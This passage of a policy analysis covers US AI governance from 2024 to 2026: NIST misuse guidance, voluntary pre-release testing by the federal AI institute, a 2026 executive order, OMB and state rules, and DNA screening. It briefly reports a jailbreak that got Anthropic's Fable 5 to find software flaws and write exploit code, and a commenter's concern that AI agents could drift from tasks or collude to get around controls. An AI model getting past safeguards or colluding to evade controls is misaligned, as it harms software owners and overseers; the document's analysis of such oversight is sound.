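The Alliance and SIIA also wanted the institute to give duties to more companies. The Alliance compared using a model to summarise a restaurant's lunch options with using it to summarise terrorist threats. The risk depends on how the model is used, and the company that builds the product knows more about that than the model's developer does. The institute responded with a section on eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores, outside auditors and the public. App stores, for example, can forbid misuse in their terms of service and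 enforce those terms.

The institute kept the original developer as its main audience because that company knows most about the model and can act earliest. This seems right for weapons and cyberattacks. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, a company that builds an app on it cannot remove that knowledge.

### Requests for more precision

Safety and health-security groups mostly wanted the institute to ask for more or to be more precise. Schuett and colleagues estimated that at least 180 released models already met the conditions on size and training method in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, though they thought that few, if any, posed serious risks in 2024. They suggested naming some models that clearly fell under the guidelines, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some that clearly did not. They also wanted developers of the most capable models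 to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) praised the biological appendix and asked for several changes to it:

- Tie safeguards to levels of risk, so that a developer knows which measures a given danger calls for.
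- Test whether the safeguards work. An uplift study could include groups using versions of a model with different levels of protection, which would show how much each level reduces the help a user gets.
- Advise developers directly against tests that involve making dangerous pathogens. The institute had written only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use harmless substitutes. The center worried that a developer might feel pressed to confirm an alarming result in a laboratory, and so create the danger it was trying to measure.
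- Cover AI models trained on biological data, which could help design new pathogens, and test whether a general chatbot can help a novice use them.

The third request seems the easiest to justify, because it would cost the institute one sentence and might prevent an accident.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the January draft "a marked improvement" but wanted independent experts involved at every stage, because a developer's own staff have an interest in the outcome. It also wanted developers to monitor for misuse without reading users' conversations indiscriminately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed an extra practice for checking whether misuse detection works. It also suggested that an AI agent could become an insider threat by drifting from its assigned task or working with other agents to get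 around controls.

That last concern goes beyond misuse by people. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and the Center for AI Policy both accepted the focus on misuse but said developers would need separate guidance on misalignment. NIST had also left misalignment out of the Generative AI Profile.

### The link to company reports

Section 4.2 of the order, which covered reports by developers, could have given the guidelines some legal force. But it tied red-team results to NIST guidance that never got past the draft stage. A temporary arrangement, under which developers reported certain tests they had already run, therefore stayed in place until the order was revoked.

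Commerce also needed a permanent rule on what companies should report and when. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed one in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, and answered questions on topics including red-team results and security. The rule had not been finalized when the order was revoked, and it never took effect.

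Final guidelines might not have made the reports fully comparable, since developers could still have chosen other practices and set their own thresholds. But the lists of documents would have given officials a common outline. An official could have seen, for example, that one company's red team had three months and outside experts while another's had two days and only its own staff, which would have been more useful than results without any context.

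### The draft's status and later guidance

NIST cited both the order and its own general statute as authority for the consultation in the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025). The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, almost eight weeks after the order's revocation, and several of the groups above submitted comments in the final days.

As of late 2026, the January draft appears to be the latest version. NIST could have finished it even after the order was revoked, because it had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act. Developers can use the draft as it stands, but it is a weak reference for a contract or statute because it is labeled a draft and rests partly on the revoked order.

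NIST has since turned to narrower documents on measurement. In January 2026, it released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, which is roughly the less resource-intensive first stage of Practice 4.1. NIST's newer draft on uplift covers the more resource-intensive kind of test. Developers that follow these documents should produce better evidence about what their models can do. To decide whether the results are good enough for release, they would still need the unfinished AI 800-1 or a framework of their own.

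## Voluntary model testing by the institute, 2024 to 2026

Written guidance leaves testing to developers. To test a new model themselves, officials need access to it, preferably before its public release. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after Biden signed the 2023 order, partly to run such tests. NIST cannot require anyone to provide a model, so the institute had to persuade companies to share theirs.

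### The agreements of August 2024

The institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gives the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The memoranda also cover joint research on how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

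The agreements went further than the order's compulsory reporting in one respect, because they allowed the institute's staff to examine the model. Section 4.2 required developers to report their own red-teaming results, and officials had to rely on the company's description of its tests.

But the companies could apparently refuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST announced no minimum testing period, no definition of a major new model, and no duty to delay a release until the institute had finished. A company could presumably deliver a model a few days before launch or ignore the institute's suggestions. Doing so would damage its relationship with the institute, but the institute could not penalize it.

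Both companies still had reasons to sign. Government specialists can check a model's knowledge of weapons against classified information that a company's own staff may not be allowed to see. A company can also mention that it let the government test its model when politicians ask whether the model is safe.

### The test of OpenAI's o1

The agreements produced, for example, a test of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The US and British institutes tested it before its release on 5 December 2024 and published their findings later that month in a NIST summary (*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and a longer technical report.

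The testers measured o1's abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with models that people could already use, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is close to the marginal-risk approach that the institute adopted in its misuse-risk guidelines a month later, although the testers did not estimate harm.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
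|---|---|---|
| US institute: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% solved | 35% solved |
| British institute: hacking challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% solved | 46% solved |
| US institute: improving a machine-learning model (0% is no improvement, 100% is the best that humans achieved) | 48% | 49% |

In the American hacking test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more in cryptography. In the British test, it did worse than the best comparison model. The institutes used different challenges, and the British set included some that had never been public. They may also have used different agent software, which lets a model use tools and try again after a mistake. Either difference could change the ranking.

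US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited and they might have reached other conclusions with more of both. They did not judge whether o1 was safe to release. That was sensible, because the two institutes had tested the same model at about the same time and disagreed on whether it was better at hacking than its competitors. Their figures would have given an official little basis for approving or blocking the release.

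### From safety institute to CAISSI

Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025, and NIST (2025) said the institute would stay within the agency. The name changed again in autumn 2026, when the government adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI).

| Name | In use | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Until June 2025 | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI |
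| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | From June 2025 | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 | The same, for commercial "SI systems" |

The 2025 change affected the institute's purpose much more than the 2026 one did. NIST says in its current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that the institute will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had tested models for cyber and biological abilities from the start, so much of its daily work probably continued.

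The new parts of the institute's mission concern competition with other countries. It assesses foreign systems, checks adversaries' systems for backdoors, and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It also works with other NIST staff to promote US dominance of international standards.

These tasks partly conflict, because an office that promotes American models abroad has some reason not to publish bad results about them. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and they may be more willing to submit them to an office that presents itself as their contact in government than to one that has "safety" in its name.

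The institute's publications have changed since the renaming. NIST lists assessments published since June 2025 of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but no assessment in that period of a single American company's model comparable to the o1 report. In July 2026, the American and British institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The institute needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it has no confidential relationship with Chinese developers to protect, which may partly explain the difference.

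### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and with xAI, which had not joined NIST's consortium in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that the institute had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

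By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That was roughly two a month since the first agreements, a respectable rate for an office with about $10 million a year.

Developers often give the institute versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. A tester who meets a refusal learns only that the safeguard worked that time. Testing a model without safeguards can show what a criminal would gain by getting past them or by stealing the weights. In its misuse-risk guidelines, the institute had asked developers to attempt similar assessments.

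The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Some tests would be impossible otherwise, since the questions themselves might reveal how to build a weapon. But outsiders cannot tell from a count of evaluations whether any led a company to change a model or postpone a launch. NIST says that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples.

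### The June 2026 order

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Anthropic had announced in April that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials wanted to secure important computer systems before attackers had similar tools. Section 3 of the order describes the scheme for testing models.

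He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

- Develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities, and use them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered.
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model in progress is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

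The 30-day period comes before a developer releases the model to those other partners, so the government could see it well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft after technology executives and a former White House adviser objected, and Trump signed the 30-day version 12 days later.

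In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An executive order could hardly have created such a requirement anyway, because only Congress could grant a general power to license AI models.

NIST has only a supporting role. The officials in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the NSA decides which models are covered. Tillipman thinks this was a mistake, because the institute already had the testing programme and the relationships with developers. One argument for choosing the NSA is that it knows more than NIST about how states attack networks. NIST and the NSA still write guidance together. In October 2026 the institute, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices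 on AI incidents in training and evaluation.

Biden's order based its reporting requirement on computing power, so a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Trump's 2026 order uses secret tests, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. Measuring ability directly is better in principle, since a model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than a larger one. Secret tests are also harder to prepare for. But the tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

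The administration finished the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. The second question affects the British institute, which helped test o1 and later tested Anthropic's safeguards.

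Tech Policy Press published a reasonable compromise in August. Officials could keep the test questions classified and publish a simple screening rule, based on computing power or ability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. Protecting the questions does not require hiding which developers must be tested.

The order may also have led the institute to publish less. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after the signing, that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The institute continued testing and published assessments of Chinese models later in the summer, so the halt was either short or limited to American models.

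### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending their software. Over the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private groups.

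Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

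The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that act, Commerce can send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about computer chips going to particular buyers in China, but it had never before used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product.

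The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same code.

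This argument rests on marginal risk, the central idea of the misuse-risk guidelines. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as well short of cutting-edge. The government may have been less worried about what the jailbreak had already produced than about the larger gaps in the model's safeguards that the same method might open. It never published its reasons, so outsiders cannot properly assess them.

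Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The institute tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July.

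The institute's tests helped get Fable back on the market, but they had not prevented its removal. The institute had worked voluntarily with Anthropic for nearly two years, yet a report from another company outweighed that work within three days of the launch. Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. NIST would have been a natural author for such a scale, and publishing one might have given Commerce a reason to wait or a better basis for acting.

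### Whether the scheme is voluntary

Many commentators concluded that the government had created a licensing system without calling it one. The Foundation for American Innovation's 26 June post *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto preapproval regime. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, made the same case at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The two organisations come from different parts of the political spectrum, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

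Their best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the order "gets the balance right". On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI had planned an open launch, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved one. Around the same time, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A company that needs the government's approval before it launches a model is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

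Conner also worries about abuse. Officials could give a favoured company early access as a trusted partner, or restrict one developer's model while allowing a competitor's, and nobody outside would know the criteria. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a contract dispute, so some observers suspected that the export controls were partly punishment. There is no direct evidence for this, and the Amazon report offers another explanation.

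The other reading relies on the order's text. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, although a compulsory scheme would need the new benchmarks. On this view the export controls are a separate matter, because they come from a 2018 statute that already gave Commerce the same power when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024. When Commerce used that power, officials still had seven weeks to finish the framework. A working framework might make such emergencies rarer, because the government would have tested a model before launch.

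Supporters of this view can also point out that Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch, so Commerce was not punishing it for staying out of a testing scheme. The Center for American Progress describes an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests, and the Fable case does not fit that description well.

Testing still seems voluntary, but releasing a very capable model seems much less so. No law requires a developer to let the institute or the NSA test its model. But since June, any developer that wants to launch against officials' wishes has had to consider that a private letter from Commerce could stop the launch the same day. Commerce had that power in 2024 too, but developers had little reason to expect the department to use it on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

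Federal contracts add another kind of pressure, because all the leading developers want the government's business. Tillipman argues that agencies can require suppliers to take part in the scheme, or prefer those that do, and the order's disclaimer does not prevent this.

Under this arrangement, the government has published no criteria for using its power, and the order gives developers no right to challenge a decision. The public cannot be sure that anyone has tested a given model, because a developer may decline testing and the government might not object. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that Biden's proposed AI rules had been flawed and too complex but at least predictable.

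Anthropic wants Congress to create a legal process that lets the government block unsafe releases. Conner also wants Congress to act, with court review of any restriction and a possible congressional override. Tillipman's proposal relies more on NIST. The institute would publish a common method for testing models, accredited outside assessors would do much of the work, and the NSA would add its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. This would suit NIST, which already writes standards for others to apply. Tillipman acknowledges that the institute lacks the money and legal basis to do this now.

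## Federal rules that gave the guidance force

In the 2023 order, Biden tried to use other federal bodies' powers to give guidance force in three areas: the government's own AI systems, critical infrastructure and purchases of synthetic DNA. The rules for government AI survived in a shorter form, without reference to NIST. The infrastructure guidelines apparently never became compulsory. The DNA rule outlasted the 2023 order, but in May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement, which had not appeared as of September 2026.

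### Minimum practices for agencies' own AI

OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed. This memorandum, numbered M-24-10, set minimum practices for two kinds of AI. Rights-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights, such as whether someone receives a benefit, and safety-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions that affect safety. Nine practices applied to both kinds, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the practices or stop using the system.

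An agency that bought a model to flag benefit claims as likely fraud would first write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose and expected benefit, who might suffer from its mistakes, and the quality of its data. If the vendor would not share the training data, the agency would need at least an adequate description of it. Staff would test the model in realistic conditions and compare its accuracy across demographic groups, and an office that had not helped develop the model would review the test results. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the model for decisions.

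After launch, the agency would monitor the model and repeat the tests at least once a year. It would have to tell people when the model contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, have a person reconsider the case. OMB also gave people a right to opt out in favour of a human decision, except where an agency used AI solely to detect fraud.

M-24-10 contains all six practices that the White House told OMB to draw from NIST's AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including public consultation, notice and checks for discrimination. OMB did not say which document each practice came from, so any division between the two is approximate. The impact assessment resembles the AI RMF's Map function, testing and monitoring resemble Measure, and the duty to reduce a risk or stop using the system resembles Manage. Notice and the opt-out are closer to the Blueprint.

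OMB required agencies to follow its own version of some of the AI RMF's ideas, and only encouraged them to use the framework itself, as a source of additional practices. This was probably the better choice, because an official can check whether an agency tested a system or had another office review it, whereas the AI RMF leaves most such choices to the organisation. But OMB kept one of the framework's weaknesses by letting each agency judge for itself whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks.

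Agencies also had several ways to avoid or delay the required practices. OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. Every agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and could decide that a system on OMB's list of presumed cases did not count as rights- or safety-impacting. The officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so had some reason to be lenient. But the officer could not delegate these decisions, had to report them to OMB within 30 days, and had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

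M-24-10 applied to federal agencies, including independent regulators that the 2023 order did not cover. OMB could include these regulators because it also relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which define "agency" more broadly. The practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses of very capable models are likely to occur. The main penalty for noncompliance was having to stop using the system. OMB stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so a claimant wrongly flagged by an AI system could not sue under it.

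### Purchasing rules for AI vendors

On 24 September 2024, OMB extended these requirements to companies through government contracts in memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Of all the rules under the order, this memorandum came closest to requiring companies to follow the Generative AI Profile in order to sell to the government.

It set special requirements for generative AI that an agency bought for general use across several offices, such as a chatbot for all its staff. The contract had to require the vendor to document its tests before and after release, its red-teaming results, and what it did about the problems it found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for tests on nine of the profile's 12 risks, including weapons information, confabulation and information security. Agencies could count documentation from the AI Safety Institute's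 tests towards the requirement, which gave developers a commercial reason to take part in voluntary testing.

The vendor had to report its red-team results, but OMB set no result that would disqualify a product. OMB also used the risk headings from NIST's April draft and linked to that draft, although the final profile had been out for two months. The difference probably mattered little, but a rule that copies guidance can go out of date as soon as the guidance changes.

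OMB gave less weight to NIST's secure-development documents. It suggested that agencies consider the SSDF when asking vendors for training records, and it named SP 800-218A in a footnote as a source of additional practices.

The purchasing rules were in force only briefly. Agencies had to bring contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI into line by 1 December 2024. For other contracts, the memorandum applied to solicitations (published requests for bids) issued from 23 March 2025, and to existing contracts extended after that date. OMB rescinded it 11 days later, on 3 April, so most vendors of general-purpose chatbots probably never had to supply the red-teaming documents.

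### What OMB kept in April 2025

OMB replaced both memoranda on the same day. Its new rules for agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
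| Minimum practices | Nine for both kinds, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Test for differences between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
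| People affected by a decision | Notice, human reconsideration and, where practicable, an opt-out | Human review and a chance to appeal |
| Small real-world pilots | Covered | Exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| AI RMF | Encouraged | Not mentioned |

Much of the structure survived, including the most important requirement, that an agency stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The agency that bought the fraud model would still have to test it, assess it and let people appeal. But it would no longer have a separate duty to tell people that AI had contributed to the decision. This makes the right to appeal less useful, because someone who doesn't know that a model flagged their claim has less reason to challenge it.

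M-25-21 also made it easier to treat a system as outside the rules. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to make that decision personally, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another official can make it and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, although the agency still has to publish a summary. Anex-Ries, an analyst quoted by FedScoop, thought the new guidance kept the core requirements "on paper" but was unsure how faithfully agencies would follow it.

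OMB rescinded the first set of practices about four months after it became compulsory and gave agencies another year to put the second set in place, which left a gap between the two.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), which replaced the earlier purchasing rules, similarly requires vendors to give agencies enough access and time to test a system, or to run the tests themselves under close monitoring. Agencies must choose their own test data for independent evaluations, and OMB says the vendor should not have access to it. Contracts must also prohibit vendors from training public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

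OMB dropped the duty to document red-teaming, the list of risks from the Generative AI Profile, and the instruction to require reports of serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours. The revised rules do not mention NIST. They add a preference for American AI and apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025.

OMB still had to write such rules after the 2023 order was revoked. It states that the AI in Government Act required M-25-21. The act also requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. Within those limits, OMB could choose the contents, and it kept several of NIST's ideas. Agencies therefore still have to test and monitor their systems, but unless a later memorandum has changed this, OMB's rules on AI use no longer direct them to NIST's methods for doing so.

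### Homeland Security's infrastructure guidelines

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure on 29 April 2024, two days after the order's deadline. The guidelines build on the AI RMF and set out a four-part strategy that owners "can consider", according to the announcement (DHS, 2024).

Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the four parts are the framework's four functions. It also lists some of the recommended measures, such as checking datasets and models, keeping people in charge of automated processes, and planning for incidents. A water company that lets a model set chemical doses might check the data behind the model, make sure an operator can override it, and practise running the plant by hand.

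The guidelines are as flexible as the framework they come from. DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* asks owners to account for their own circumstances, because the risks depend so much on the setting. It also asks them to agree with AI vendors on who is responsible for which safeguards, according to the security company Duo. The advice is sensible, but a small water company would have little influence over a large AI developer.

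The order gave officials 240 days, ending on 25 December 2024, to start making the guidelines compulsory, but regulators did not have to finish a rule by then. US agencies usually need a year or more to issue a regulation because they must publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them. Regulators would also have had to rewrite the guidelines, since an inspector cannot enforce advice that a company "can consider".

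It is unclear whether any regulator began this work, but it seems unlikely. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote in January 2025 that the government had generally taken a lighter approach to AI and often opted for collaborative industry guidelines. The firm was describing another DHS framework, which set out voluntary responsibilities for five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure owners. Trump revoked the order 26 days after the 240-day period ended, so even a regulator that had started on time would still have been at an early stage.

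The guidelines were voluntary for companies and carried no penalties. They could remain useful as advice without the order, but the plan to make them mandatory depended on it. A regulator with suitable powers could still adopt parts of them under its own statute, though it has less reason to do so without the president's instruction.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The DNA rule affected private organisations more directly, because the government funded many of the customers. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was also ready on 29 April 2024. Companies sell nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) made to order. The framework also covers makers of benchtop machines that laboratories can use to produce their own.

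*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an article that RAND lists among its external publications, traces government advice on screening to voluntary guidance from 2010. Companies turned that guidance into industry standards, which they updated in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services revised its guidance in 2023. Under Biden's order, following the screening rules became a condition of federal research funding.

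*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what suppliers had to do: screen customers and their orders, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records, protect their information, and attest that they did all this. Suppliers checked each order by comparing its sequence with known ones, and if the closest match came from a dangerous agent that federal law regulates, they had to treat the order as a sequence of concern.

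The legal duty fell on the customer. A federally funded laboratory that bought from a supplier outside the framework would presumably put its grant at risk. Suppliers had no duty to screen, but one that screened orders from universities would probably screen all orders, because sorting them by the customer's source of funding would take extra work.

The rule did not stop a buyer without federal money from using a supplier that did not screen, and someone planning an attack would have a reason to look for one. The rule also relied on suppliers' own attestations. In the 2023 order, the White House had told DHS to develop a way to stress-test suppliers' screening and to report on the results every year, which would have provided a check on those attestations.

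According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NIST worked with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together researchers and companies, on standards, best practices and resources to help suppliers comply. The funding condition did not require suppliers to use any of this work.

The timetable had several stages:

- 29 April 2024: OSTP released the framework.
- 26 October 2024: the 180 days for funding agencies to introduce the condition ended.
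- 13 October 2026: the first version of the rules on which sequences to screen for was due to end.

The framework remained OSTP's policy after Trump revoked the 2023 order. More than three months later, on 5 May 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. Trump also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed that request in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It wanted Congress to write the funding rule into law and to support screening beyond federally funded buyers.

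The replacement did not arrive on time. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed, and he asked for an answer by 17 July (Ossoff, 2026). The Congressional Research Service could not determine by July whether the government had replaced the old framework, according to Legis1 (2026). In September, the federal health-preparedness office's website still had a notice that agencies "will revise or replace" the old framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

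It is also unclear what a laboratory must do in the meantime. The article on the history of screening policy describes the May 2025 order as revoking the funding requirements, while ASPR announces only a future revision. A cautious university should probably keep buying from suppliers that screen, since this costs it little. But a supplier deciding whether to pay for better screening has no firm date or text to plan for.

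This is a poor result for a measure with unusually wide support. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) calls the subject a rare point of consensus. Screening appeals partly because it does not depend on the cooperation of AI developers. If a model gave someone a recipe for a pathogen, the person might still need to order DNA, and a supplier could refuse the order whichever model had helped.

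A bill introduced in the House would have NIST run a consortium and work on screening tools and standards, and would authorise $5 million a year for the consortium from 2026 to 2030. That would give the technical work a more secure basis than an executive order. The standards would still be voluntary unless Congress also required suppliers to screen, or required buyers to choose suppliers that screen.

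## State laws that refer to NIST documents

Some state legislatures have used NIST's voluntary documents in laws that impose duties on companies. States can pass such laws without the president, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not affect them. The laws usually include a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it followed a named framework.

Colorado passed the strongest of these laws in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The Texas law is in force but protects fewer companies than it first appears to. California's law on the most capable models does not mention NIST, but it could make some of NIST's advice binding on a developer that chooses to adopt it.

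### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan.

A company using a high-risk system had to run a risk-management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The state attorney general could demand to see the company's risk-management policy. These requirements would have given the AI RMF more force over private companies than any federal rule had.

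The law also offered an affirmative defence, which a company had to prove itself. The company had to show that it had discovered and fixed a violation through user feedback, an internal review, or red-teaming as NIST uses the term, and that it otherwise complied with the latest AI RMF and ISO 42001, or with another framework at least as strict as the statute.

Suppose a lender's red team had found that its scoring model rejected older applicants more often than younger ones with the same finances. If the lender corrected the model and met the framework condition, it would have had a defence against the attorney general, but not against a rejected applicant who sued under another discrimination law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* tells companies that the act contains "strong safe harbors", which is fair only for cases that the attorney general brings.

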